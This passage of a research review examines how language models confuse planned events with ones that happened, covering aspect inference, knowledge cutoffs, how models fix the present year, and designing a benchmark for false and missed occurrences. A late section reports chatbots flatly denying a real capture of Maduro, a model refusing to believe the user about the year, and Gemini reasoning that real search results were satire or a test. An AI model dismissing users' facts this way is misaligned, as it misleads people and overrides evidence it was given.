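| 1.5 billion | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 53% | 20% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 61% | 24% | 98% |
| 32 billion | 9% | 53% | 92% |
| 72 billion | 16% | 43% | 97% |

In the paper's own figures, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one, and the 72-billion model did worse than the 32-billion one. Performance therefore did not improve with every increase in size, although the paper calls the relationship monotonic. The error did fall sharply somewhere between 14 and 32 billion parameters. All the models belong to one family, so other families may not have the same threshold.

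### People also infer completion

It may be unfair to call these answers mistakes if people would give them too. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native English speakers similar questions. Participants used a slider to show whether a sentence such as "I was boiling an egg" necessarily meant that "I boiled an egg" was also true. For open-ended activities like listening to music, nearly everyone said yes, as the theory predicts. For actions with an endpoint, the theory predicts no, but the answers were mostly no for some phrases, mostly yes for others, and divided for the rest.

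Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025) suspected that people were relying on their knowledge of the world, since people rarely stop boiling an egg halfway through but often abandon novels. In a second experiment, reported in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, they added an explicit interruption to each sentence, such as a camping stove running out of fuel. Answers moved towards no for almost all instantaneous events, such as catching a ball, but for only about half of the longer actions. Some of the rest, like writing a novel, had already received mostly no answers, while others stayed divided. People still disagreed about whether someone who lost interest and never finished the last chapter had "read a book", perhaps because one can read a book for an afternoon without reaching the end.

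Ma and Miyao acknowledge as a limitation that their labels may differ from human judgements. They say they aimed to measure models against established linguistic theory, and they leave comparison with people to later work. Their prompt also told the models not to use common sense. This is a reasonable defence of the labels, but without human answers to the same 400 items, nobody can say how much of the error is specific to models.

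De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*. They used 16 short stories that linguists had written for experiments on people. Each story had a version with a completed action ("Lena ran downstairs") and one with an ongoing action ("Lena was running downstairs"). They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to judge statements about the action's result, and varied the wording of each prompt in 30 ways.

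| Story has | Statement | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ran" | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| "ran" | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| "was running" | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| "was running" | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

People also departed from the expected answers, but much less often than the models did. When the story says only that Lena was running down, de Langis and colleagues treat "not downstairs" as true, whereas by Ma and Miyao's standard the right answer would be "unknown". The models could answer "both" or "can't decide" but did so only 9% of the time, which limits the effect of this difference. Larger models showed no clear advantage on these questions, in contrast to Qwen2.5's results on ImperfectiveNLI.

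People also tend to assume that an action was completed, but the models showed this tendency more strongly. The similarity to people is a weak excuse when the goal is to reduce false reports of events, because a summary that states a likely guess as fact still goes beyond its source. Assuming completion is also much less safe for building a bridge, negotiating a merger or holding a trial than for boiling an egg.

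Pruś and colleagues' second study also tested GPT-4, asking about each phrase 100 times at each of three randomness settings. Without context, GPT-4 said that "I was eating a strawberry" meant "I ate a strawberry" 94% of the time. When the sentence said that a bird had stolen the strawberry, GPT-4 never gave that answer. For 19 of the 20 longer actions, it inferred completion less than 5% of the time after an interruption. The exception was reading a book, where "yes" answers rose from 0 to 85% with the interruption. Twenty phrases is a small sample, but these results suggest that GPT-4 did not share the small models' failure to account for interruptions.

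Ma and Miyao's figure of 53 to 100% therefore does not apply to language models in general. It was already out of date for larger models when they published it, as their own Qwen2.5 results show. It is still relevant to small models, which companies use where speed or privacy matters. Willison guessed that a small model running on the phone had written Apple's false headlines.

### Prompts that replace one error with another

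Ma and Miyao tried three changes to the prompt. The first added the linguistic rule itself: the progressive does not imply completion for goal-directed actions, but for activities it does imply that the action occurred. The second asked the model to reason about whether the action had an endpoint and reached it before answering. The third asked the model to list three ways in which the action could occur without the stated result, and then to answer. The results for Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, were:

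| Prompt | "Was building": correctly "unknown" | "Was running": correctly "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 98% |
| With the linguistic rule | 36% | 99% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 67% | 65% |
| With three failure scenarios | 97% | 0% |

With the last prompt, Llama-3.1 almost stopped inferring that the carpenter finished the gazebo, but it also stopped accepting that athletes who were running ran. Gemma 2 similarly scored 100% on the building sentences and 0% on the running sentences. In terms of event status, these prompts replaced false occurrences with missed ones. Testing only the building sentences would have made the problem look solved.

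The design of the last prompt explains part of this. Athletes cannot be running without having run, so the instruction required the model to invent something impossible and then take it into account. The step-by-step prompt was also leading, because its question was whether the action "was completed", which is the wrong question about running. In one example, a model's response treated "were running" as present tense and concluded that the athletes might still be running.

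The rule by itself did better than the consistent trade-off that Ma and Miyao describe. For Llama-3.1, it improved one column of results without lowering the other. For Qwen2.5, it raised accuracy on building from 47 to 89% and reduced it on running from 97 to 72%, a larger gain than loss. It helped Mistral's model only slightly and DeepSeek's not at all. Telling a model about the distinction is therefore worth trying, provided that the test includes events that did happen.

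Li and colleagues saw the same pattern while building MAVEN-FACT, when they wanted GPT-3.5 to flag events that might not have happened. When they asked it to choose one of the five labels directly, it identified 96% of the events that had happened but only 19% of the others. When they asked a two-way question with step-by-step rules and a default of "not a fact" for doubtful cases, it identified 97% of the others but only 16.5% of the events that had happened. They could accept this because human annotators reviewed every flagged event. A news summariser with the same settings would present most events that had happened as doubtful.

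### Whether models encode the distinction but ignore it

Ma and Miyao argue that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" internally, but that a bias toward assuming projects succeed overrides it in their answers. If they are right, training would need to change how a model uses this distinction; otherwise, it would need to teach the distinction first.

Ma and Miyao's evidence comes from vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words in context. They measured how similar the vectors for "was building" and "built" were, did the same for their other telic verbs, and compared the results for four classes of verb. The typical similarity was about 0.75 for verbs of creation, such as "build", and about 0.78 for verbs of motion to a goal, such as "cross", where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Yet the models made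 more errors on creation verbs. Ma and Miyao reason that if errors came from failing to encode the difference between the two forms, the verbs with the most similar vectors should have produced the most errors, but they found the opposite.

The main problem is that the vectors came from BERT, not from any of the seven models that made the errors. BERT is a much smaller and older model with a different design, so Llama or Mistral may encode something else. The correlation also rests on four data points, one per verb class, and the motion class contains only eight verbs. With a p-value of 0.07, the correlation is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The vectors for "was building" and "built" can also differ for reasons unrelated to completion, such as grammar and the words that usually surround them.

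The claim may still be right. A fairer test would use the internal states of the same model that gives the answers. One could train a simple classifier on Llama's states to detect whether a sentence shows an action as completed, then test it on the items Llama gets wrong. If the classifier gets those items right, the information was in Llama's states and Llama did not use it.

Studies of a related question, whether models can tell unlikely events from impossible ones, give some support to the idea that models encode more than their output shows. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences. In the hardest comparison, all the models gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time, for example rating a car that got a parking ticket from "the brake" above one that got it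 from "the explorer". But *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations of probable, improbable and impossible events reflect human judgements of plausibility. Neither study is about whether an event took place, however, and they used different materials.

### Hedges and hearsay in newer models

Two studies from the second half of 2026 cover hedging words and reported speech. Neither reruns the MAVEN-FACT or ImperfectiveNLI tests, so they can't show how much current models have improved on them.

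*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests reasoning with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Its 14,320 prompts cover ten valid and three invalid patterns of inference. Only 9 of 29 models did better than a random baseline, mainly because models tended to favour one answer regardless of the logic. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether they contained a negation.

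The benchmark is harder than reading event status in one respect, which is that it requires inference. To classify "the summit will probably open on Friday" as an anticipated event, a model has to detect "probably" but doesn't have to derive anything from it. A model could therefore score low on the benchmark and still read hedges correctly in a news story. The effect of question wording is more directly useful for testing event status. "Did the summit open?" and "Is it false that the summit opened?" should get consistent answers, and a result based on only one of them may measure a model's tendency to say yes.

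Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested newer models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In separate conversations, the model also read an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Jhang introduced this sentence either as something else "you learned" or as hearsay ("Someone said that"), which a careful reader should give less weight.

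In all fifteen model set-ups, estimates moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In thirteen of them, "someone said" moved estimates 2 to 9 points less than "you learned" did. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a small Qwen model. In several set-ups, estimates also moved the wrong way more often with "someone said" than with "you learned".

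Most current models distinguish a report from a fact, at least slightly. It is unclear whether they do so enough, because the data mark only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate, and Jhang makes no claim about how far it should move. An anonymous "someone" is also a much weaker source than an organising committee that announces its own schedule, so a model could rightly discount it more. Even a model that lowers its estimate may not reflect that doubt in its writing. It could put the chance that a bridge has opened at 70% and still write, in a one-line summary, that it opened.

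## What date a model takes to be the present

Even if a model correctly reads "the summit will open on Friday" as a plan, it still has to determine whether that Friday has passed. Without a stated date, it has to rely on training text from many different years.

### Why training text has no single "now"

Most training text comes from web crawls, which mix old and new pages, so an IOC statement that a city "will host" the Games can appear alongside reports of the opening ceremony. Publishers rarely change the verbs in old previews. Unless developers label each text with its date, the training data often doesn't show which page is older.

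A published cutoff is roughly the date of the newest training text, but it doesn't show how much of the text is that new. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that best matches what a model learned. One model can have different effective cutoffs for tax law, Wikipedia and a newspaper. To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on these versions, a score that falls as the model gets better at predicting a text, and looked for the month with the lowest average.

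Models trained on the Pile, an older public collection of training text, best predicted Wikipedia articles in their March 2020 wording, which matches the date of the collection's own copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajamas model best predicted the mid-2019 wording, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the cause and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajamas came from versions older than 2023, because even recent crawls contain a lot of old material. Developers' software for removing duplicates missed near-copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers had excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still learned Wikipedia's text from copies on other sites and had an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

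If the article on the Tokyo Games was typical, RedPajamas probably learned more from versions that described the Games as upcoming than from versions that described them as over. That would make a model more likely to treat events that have happened as still to come. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts a given wording, and Cheng and colleagues didn't ask the models whether anything had happened.

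### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Measuring perplexity requires a model's word probabilities, which companies often don't release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven a week. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm looks for dates after which the average score drops.

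| Model | Developer's published cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

All four models gave an earlier cutoff than their developers did, and GPT-OSS-120B's answer was almost three years too early. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find its cutoff.

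Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and to 0.05 after December 2024. Over the same three periods, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double drops like this come from separate phases of training. But eleven of the models they tested, from nine companies, have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a phase of training in the same week. A change in the questions, or in how much of the web covers later news, could produce the same pattern, so the first drop is weak evidence about how any particular company trained its model.

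The benchmark also leaves out scheduled events. For example, Pęzik and colleagues rejected a question about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral, which newspapers had announced in advance. This makes sense for finding a cutoff, since a model could get the date from a preview without having any text from after the funeral. But with these events left out, a high score doesn't show that a model can tell anticipated events from events that happened.

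One reported weakness is that the grading model may also fail to recognize that an event has happened. If a model is asked about George Foreman's death and answers that he is still alive as of 2025, the grading model may accept this as correct.

### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

The date a model treats as the present can differ from the date its knowledge ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the former in two ways.

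The first measure is the *tense-implied year*, the earliest year for which a model gives present and future verb forms together a higher probability than past forms. They gave a model the words "In 2019 there" and compared the probability that the next word would be "was" or "were" with the probability of "is", "are" or "will", then repeated this for a range of years. If the past forms are more likely up to 2022 and the present and future forms are more likely from 2023, the model's tense-implied year is 2023.

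The second is the *stated year*, the year a model gives when asked, averaged over ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

In 13 base models, which are pre-trained but not fine-tuned, the year implied by tense differed from the actual end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. It was correct for four models, one or two years early for eight, and one year late for one.

The perplexity method was off by 2.71 years for the same models. This comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who wanted to know which version of a source a model matches best. Mid-2019 is a reasonable answer to that question for RedPajamas, although it is a bad estimate of when the training data ends.

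The tense-implied year comes from patterns in the training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues could check this with OLMo2, a family of models whose training data is public. Pre-training used a large general crawl in the first stage and a smaller, curated collection in the second. From the first stage to the second, the tense-implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Counting which verbs follow phrases like "In 2019 there" in the two collections gave 2020 for the first and 2024 for the second.

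Models learn during fine-tuning which year to state as the present. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers to ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, it answered 2023 to all ten.

To find out what caused the change, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the data, it answered 2223. Fine-tuning alone made the answers consistent, but the years in the examples determined which year the model gave.

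### Changing the year

Developers usually update what a model takes to be the present with a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo2 model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" and then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the year in the prompt in 94.6% of these 351 trials, while the year implied by its verb tenses matched in 1.7%. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

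They also tried fine-tuning on data with shifted years, and weight editing, which directly changes selected parameters to alter a particular association. They edited the stated year separately from the link between years and tenses. The table shows three of their eight individual targets, with the stated year first and the tense-implied year second.

| Method | Target 2008 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
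|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after fine-tuning with one | 2008 / 2020 | 2029 / 2029 | 2058 / 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2008 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2058 / 2050 |
| Weight edit for the stated year | 2008 / 2022 | 2029 / 2022 | 2058 / 2022 |
| Weight edit for tense | 2023 / 2005 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2060 |

Each weight edit changed the year it was meant to change and barely changed the other. Shifted fine-tuning changed both years when the target was near the original date, but when the target was 2223, the tense-implied year went back to 2022.

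The year a model treats as the present when choosing a verb tense and the year it gives when asked for the current one seem to depend on different parts of the network. For tense, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the larger OLMo2 model's internal states, at the position of the year in the sentence. Copying in the value from a sentence about a different year changed the verb's tense to match that year. They found no comparable location that worked across different ways of asking for the current year.

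The 1.7% figure may understate how well system prompts work in ordinary use. Most of the 351 targets are years that nobody would put in a system prompt, such as 1900 or 2250. The tense-implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the targets could have matched, and about six did. A method that worked for every year within a decade of 2023, but for no others, would score only 6%. Developers mostly need to move the date forward by a year or two, but none of the eight individual targets falls between 2018 and 2028.

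The prompt did work for 2029, the nearest future target, but the model still gave a lot of probability to the wrong tense for many of the years. Van Adrichem and colleagues also measured how sharply the verbs switched from past to future at the target year, with 0 as a perfect score. For 2029, the prompted model scored 0.91 and the model with the weight edit for tense scored 0.09.

The failure is also less uniform in newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested system prompts on nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families. Qwen3.5-27B stated the target year every time, and the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in 53.3% of trials. It therefore matched about 187 of the 351 targets, many of which must have been far from the end of its training data. No other model exceeded 40% on tense. Qwen3.5-9B also stated every target correctly but matched only 1.1% on tense, while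 Gemma 3 4B did better on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%).

Model size alone doesn't explain these differences, and van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models. A developer can't assume that a dated system prompt will or won't change a model's tenses, even if the model repeats the date correctly.

### From verbs to events

The main experiments measure which verb follows a year, not whether answers about particular events become wrong. A model might prefer "In 2025 there will" and still correctly report who won an election in 2025, especially if it has an article about the result.

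Two smaller experiments in the same study, run only on OLMo2, bear more directly on the error of mistaking anticipated events for ones that happened. In one, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games were due in 2026, well after the end of the training data. The experiment used 29 such phrases for events from 2010 to 2028. The models preferred the past tense throughout, even for events still to come. This preference was stronger in fine-tuned models than in base models.

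Continuing a sentence with "there were" presents the event as having happened, so this is close to a false occurrence. But the opening words may be partly responsible, since people mostly write "During the..." about the past. One of the future events, the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, is also ambiguous because the city hosted the Games in 1932 and 1984.

In the other experiment, models had to name the most recent winner, host or office-holder for 18 recurring events and positions. Base models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data for 4% of prompts. They gave an outdated answer for 81% and one that had never been true for the remaining 15%. The fine-tuned models gave the current answer for 25% of prompts and declined to answer 54%.

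One would expect this from training text that mixes many years, because people have had longer to write about the 2012 Olympic host than the 2021 one. Naming the older host as the most recent also implies that the later Games haven't taken place. A model can therefore produce a missed occurrence even when its training text reported the event as finished.

A model that has the right date for the present must still place events correctly in relation to it. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* with TimeStress, a set of 521,000 statements about 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period. For example, they compared the probability a model gives to "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" with the probability it gives to that answer when the year is 1998. The model passes if the answer is more likely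 with the correct date.

The five best of 18 models won 72 to 83% of comparisons. A stricter test required a model to win every comparison for a fact, with dates given as a year, a month or a day. The best model on this test, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, passed for 6% of facts. A single loss among hundreds of comparisons is enough to fail, so the model may have won most comparisons for the other 94%.

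The kinds of mistakes are more worrying than the pass rate. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model got at least 95% of comparisons right, but not all. Of the wrong dates that a model preferred to a correct one, 9% were away from the midpoint of the fact's valid period by at least three times that period's length. For an eight-year presidency, that is at least 24 years. Knowledge also failed to carry over between years, months and days in 38% of cases, so a model could be right about 2011 and wrong about a day in March 2011.

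Every fact in TimeStress was true before 2021 and had ended, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results suggest that knowing today's date won't always be enough for a model to work out from memory whether something has happened, but they don't show how models handle plans.

### Models that deny the date or the news

Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two first-hand complaints from 2025. In September, Willison asked Nano Banana, a Google model, for key events of December 2024. Its reply placed that month in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025. In November, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept generating reasons why he must be playing a trick. Willison's case is more puzzling because the model's training data included text from after December 2024.

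The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, describes a similar problem with Gemini 3.0 Pro that is visible mainly in the model's reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model searched the web and gave the right answer, but its reasoning described the 2026 search results as "alternate reality or satire". When the prompt for another question gave the current date as 12 February 2026, the reasoning treated the date as further evidence of a test.

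According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so these cases are mostly wasted effort. In one riskier case, a user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model searched for scheduled events and concluded in its reasoning that the user wanted a "future forecast" framed as "current news". An answer written on that basis could present plans as things that had happened, so doubting the date can lead a model to report false events as well as miss real ones.

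In a third case, some chatbots denied an event that had already happened. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts how *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture within hours. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the claim. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question properly.

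*Wired* attributed the errors to knowledge cutoffs. The cutoff for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's researchers instead blame inconsistent decisions about when to search the web. When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly, and the underlying model is unlikely to have changed in two days. Their explanation is plausible, but they can't rule out other causes because they repeated the question only once, two days later, when far more coverage was online.

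Neither explanation accounts for the wording of the denial. A model whose information ends in September 2024 has no evidence that a raid in January 2026 did not happen. It could have answered that it had no record of one and that its information might be out of date. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which CJR calls technically accurate, but also stated, without a date, that there had been no invasion. Without a search, a more accurate estimate of the current date would have helped only if the model had also treated the months since its cutoff as a period it had no information about.

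## Building a test for the error

A test for false and missed occurrences needs events that were only plans on one date and had happened, moved or fallen through by a later date. The best-known benchmarks of temporal reasoning contain almost no such events, but they are still useful to study because their builders ran into problems that a new test will share.

### What existing benchmarks measure

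*Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) introduces TempReason, a dataset with three levels of question. The simplest questions involve only dates, such as "What is the year after 2010?" The second level covers what was true at a given time, such as which team Lionel Messi played for in 2010, and the third covers what came before or after something else, such as Messi's next team after Barcelona. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that mostly records things that have already happened.

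*TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines ten datasets on date arithmetic, common sense about time, and the order of events. GPT-4's average score was 19.4% below that of people. *TRAM* (Wang and Zhao, 2023) contains 526,668 multiple-choice questions, on which GPT-4 averaged 84.4% and human experts 95.2%. More than half of TRAM's questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, and Wang and Zhao picked these by keywords such as "tomorrow" and "postpone". A few may well depend on whether a postponed event took place, but they are not labelled.

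In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) generated 2,800 questions about invented relationships and 1,850 about calendar arithmetic. The "Schedule" questions are about finding a time when two people are both free for a meeting, not about whether a scheduled event happened.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a study of calendar arithmetic, reports newer scores for TRAM and Test of Time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 95.2% on TRAM's multiple-choice questions, the same as the human experts, but 67.0% when it had to write short answers and 66.9% on Test of Time. GPT-5 nano scored 89.4%, 43.6% and 32.0%, in the same order. Formatting explains some of the low scores, since the scoring program for Test of Time marks as wrong any answer it can't parse. Both models are small and more than a year old, so TRAM's multiple-choice version is probably too easy to distinguish between current large models.

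*UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) uses no real facts. Its 10,800 questions describe trucks and aeroplanes moving packages between invented places and ask where a package is at, say, 10:53 PM. When the text gave the start and end of each step, GPT-4o answered 93.7% of questions correctly. When it gave only durations and some steps could overlap, GPT-4o got 42.9%, while people got 84.4% on a small sample.

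These questions are closer to testing event status than they look, because a model has to work out which steps are over by 10:53. Some also delay a step, for example by adding 66 minutes to a truck's journey. But apart from the stated delays, every step happens on time, so a model would lose no marks by assuming that every scheduled event took place. That assumption is a main cause of false occurrences.

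*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts that change, such as who runs a company. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 79.4%. In one task, models answered a question about the past after reading a paragraph about a later date. For example, a question about the US president in 2007 was paired with a report of the 2024 election. The later paragraph reduced five models' scores by an average of 47.66% relative to their scores without it. When the question was about the end of 2024 and the paragraph was outdated, the average reduction was only 18.17%.

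The outdated paragraphs test something like missed occurrences, since naming the previous chief executive implies that the successor hasn't taken over. The later paragraphs mostly test whether a model can ignore information from the wrong period. Zhu and colleagues also asked who would hold a position in 2050. The right answer was "Unknown", which GPT-4o gave 99.4% of the time and Llama 3 70B gave 28.9% of the time. However, nobody has announced who will be president in 2050, so these questions contain no plan that a model could mistake for a fact.

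Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and recorded the exact day of each event. They put different dates before each headline, such as "It is 5 July, 2023", and looked for the date at which the model assigned the whole text the highest probability. They compared years first, then months within the right year, then days within the right month. The best model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, got the year right for 55.2% of headlines and the exact date right for 2.1%. Picking one of the seven years at random would be right for 14% of headlines.

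This dataset tests whether a model can date an event, not whether it can tell if the event happened. It could supply a new test with events that happened, because each headline is dated to the day. Cancelled, postponed and pending events would have to come from elsewhere, since none of these benchmarks contrasts anticipated events with ones that happened.

### Building the items

The tester should take events from calendars and previews published before anyone knew the outcome, then look up what happened to each. Searching for the word "cancelled" is quicker, but it finds famous cancellations, many from 2020, and a model could do well by treating that year as a sign of cancellation. If 5% of scheduled events fall through, finding 100 of them requires checking about 2,000 calendar entries. Each event that fell through should be paired with one of the same kind that went ahead, such as a festival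 with a festival.

The test also needs pending events, which must be ones that people have already scheduled. Van Adrichem and colleagues met the same limit in their experiment with named events, where they could not write prompts about the far future because there are no facts about it yet.

For each event, the tester collects at least one text from before the planned date and one from after it. If the event was postponed, the tester also collects the announcement of the new date. Suppose an article dated 3 March announces that a museum will open on 12 June. An article dated 1 June reports that the opening has been moved to 4 September, and one dated 5 September reports that the museum opened the day before. The tester can use these three texts to write five items for the question "Has the museum opened?"

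| Reference date | Articles supplied | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | March | Not yet; the opening is due on 12 June |
| 20 June | March | Unknown; the opening was due on 12 June |
| 20 June | March and June | No; the opening is now due on 4 September |
| 10 September | March and June | Unknown; the opening was due on 4 September |
| 10 September | All three | Yes, on 4 September |

Answering "yes" is a false occurrence in the first four rows, even on 10 September, when it happens to be true. Answering "no" is a missed occurrence in the last row. A flat "no" where the answer is unknown also goes beyond the evidence, but it fits neither definition, so the tester should count it separately.

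The first two rows use the same article and differ only in the reference date. A model that gives the same answer to both is ignoring the date. Rerunning each item without the date, and then without the article, helps separate misreading from a wrong idea of the present.

The test should also give the date in more than one form. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Walat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) replaced years such as "2019" with phrases such as "5 years ago". Six models then failed on 28 to 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, although all of them could work out which year was five years ago. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* reports that results on ExAnte, a benchmark that asks models to answer as of a past date, depend on whether the prompt states the cutoff explicitly.

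Each item needs a direct question, such as "Did it happen?" or "Has it opened?", and an indirect task. For the indirect task, the tester asks for a two-sentence summary or a timeline and checks what it implies about the event. A model may answer the direct question correctly because the question draws attention to the event's status, then write "the museum, which opened in June" in a summary. Apple's darts headline was an error on an indirect task, because nobody had asked the software whether Littler had won.

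Questions that take the event for granted, such as "How many people came to the opening?", are also useful. Walat and colleagues give an example of how much the form of a question can matter. A model correctly names the Nobel Prize in Physics as the award that Yoichiro Nambu received in 2008, but when asked when Nambu received the Nobel Prize in Physics, it answers "He never did". A test with only one of these questions would record a success or a missed occurrence, depending on which one it used.

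Timelines need their own grading rule, because an entry like "12 June: museum opens" can describe either a plan or an event that took place. A sensible rule is to read an entry dated before the reference date as a claim that the event happened, unless the entry marks it as planned. A summary or timeline that omits the event makes neither error, but a model that omits every difficult event isn't much use, so the results should include the number of omissions.

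Every right answer must be stored with the date on which it was true. TempReason, which Tan and colleagues built from a copy of Wikidata dated 20 November 2022, lists Hirofumi Yoshimura as governor of Osaka Prefecture "from Apr 2019 to Dec 2022". Because that end date is later than the data, it probably means "still in office". A test that took the date literally would mark a model wrong for saying that Yoshimura was still governor in 2023.

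"Pending" goes out of date in the same way. "Not yet" stays correct if the question has a fixed reference date of 20 May, but if the question refers to "today", the label expires by 12 June, or earlier if the organisers cancel. The tester should therefore store the reference date and the next planned date with the dates already attached to each event-status label, and record any new status in a new item.

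### Counting the errors

Suppose the finished test has 400 items. In 200 of them, the evidence shows that the event is cancelled, postponed or pending. In the other 200, the event took place. The model reports 60 of the first 200 events as having happened, so its false occurrence rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. It treats 20 of the 200 events that took place as pending, so its missed occurrence rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%.

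Two programs that never read the text provide a useful comparison, one always answering "was planned" and the other always answering "happened". The table also gives each program's accuracy (how often it is right about whether the event took place) on this balanced test and on a sample in which 95% of the events took place.

| | False occurrence | Missed occurrence | Accuracy, 50% took place | Accuracy, 95% took place |
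|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30% | 10% | 80% | 89% |
| Always "was planned" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Always "happened" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

The model scores 89% on that sample (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70%). Always answering "happened" scores six points higher, so it looks good there, as it does on MAVEN-FACT. If the test reported only false occurrences, a program that always answers "was planned" would get a perfect score, and a developer could approach that score by training a model to hedge about everything. Reporting both error rates shows that both programs fail.

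The reliability of the answer "it happened" depends on the mix of events, even though the two rates stay the same. In the balanced test, the model gives that answer 240 times and is wrong 60 times, or 25%. Among 1,000 events of which 950 took place, it would give that answer 870 times and be wrong 15 times, or 1.7%. A newsroom deciding whether to use the model needs this percentage for its own mix of events. But the 15 mistakes concern plans that fell through or were still open, which are often the ones readers care about.

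Having few non-occurrences in the sample also makes the false occurrence rate less precise. With 60 errors in 200 items, the rate is 30% and its 95% confidence interval is about 24 to 37%. A sample of 400 in which 95% of the events took place contains only 20 non-occurrences. Six errors among those 20 also give a rate of 30%, but the interval is about 15 to 52%. These intervals assume that the items are independent. The museum's five items are not, so the number of separate events matters more than the number of questions.

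The 30% can also combine very different error rates. If half of the 200 non-occurrences are pending events and half are cancelled or postponed, the 60 errors could be 55 in one group and 5 in the other. A model that makes 55 errors on pending events is filling in outcomes that nobody has reported, while one that makes them on cancelled or postponed events is overlooking announcements in the text. These problems need different fixes, so each group should have its own error rate.

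### Contamination by later training text

A model may answer from memory because its training text included the outcome. Uddin and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from three older benchmarks, including TempReason, without the accompanying articles, and it still answered 33 to 44% correctly. With the articles, it answered 66 to 80% correctly on the six question sets for which they could also make altered versions. When they replaced the answers in the articles with other names, its accuracy fell to between 28 and 57%, which suggests that some of its correct answers had come from memory.

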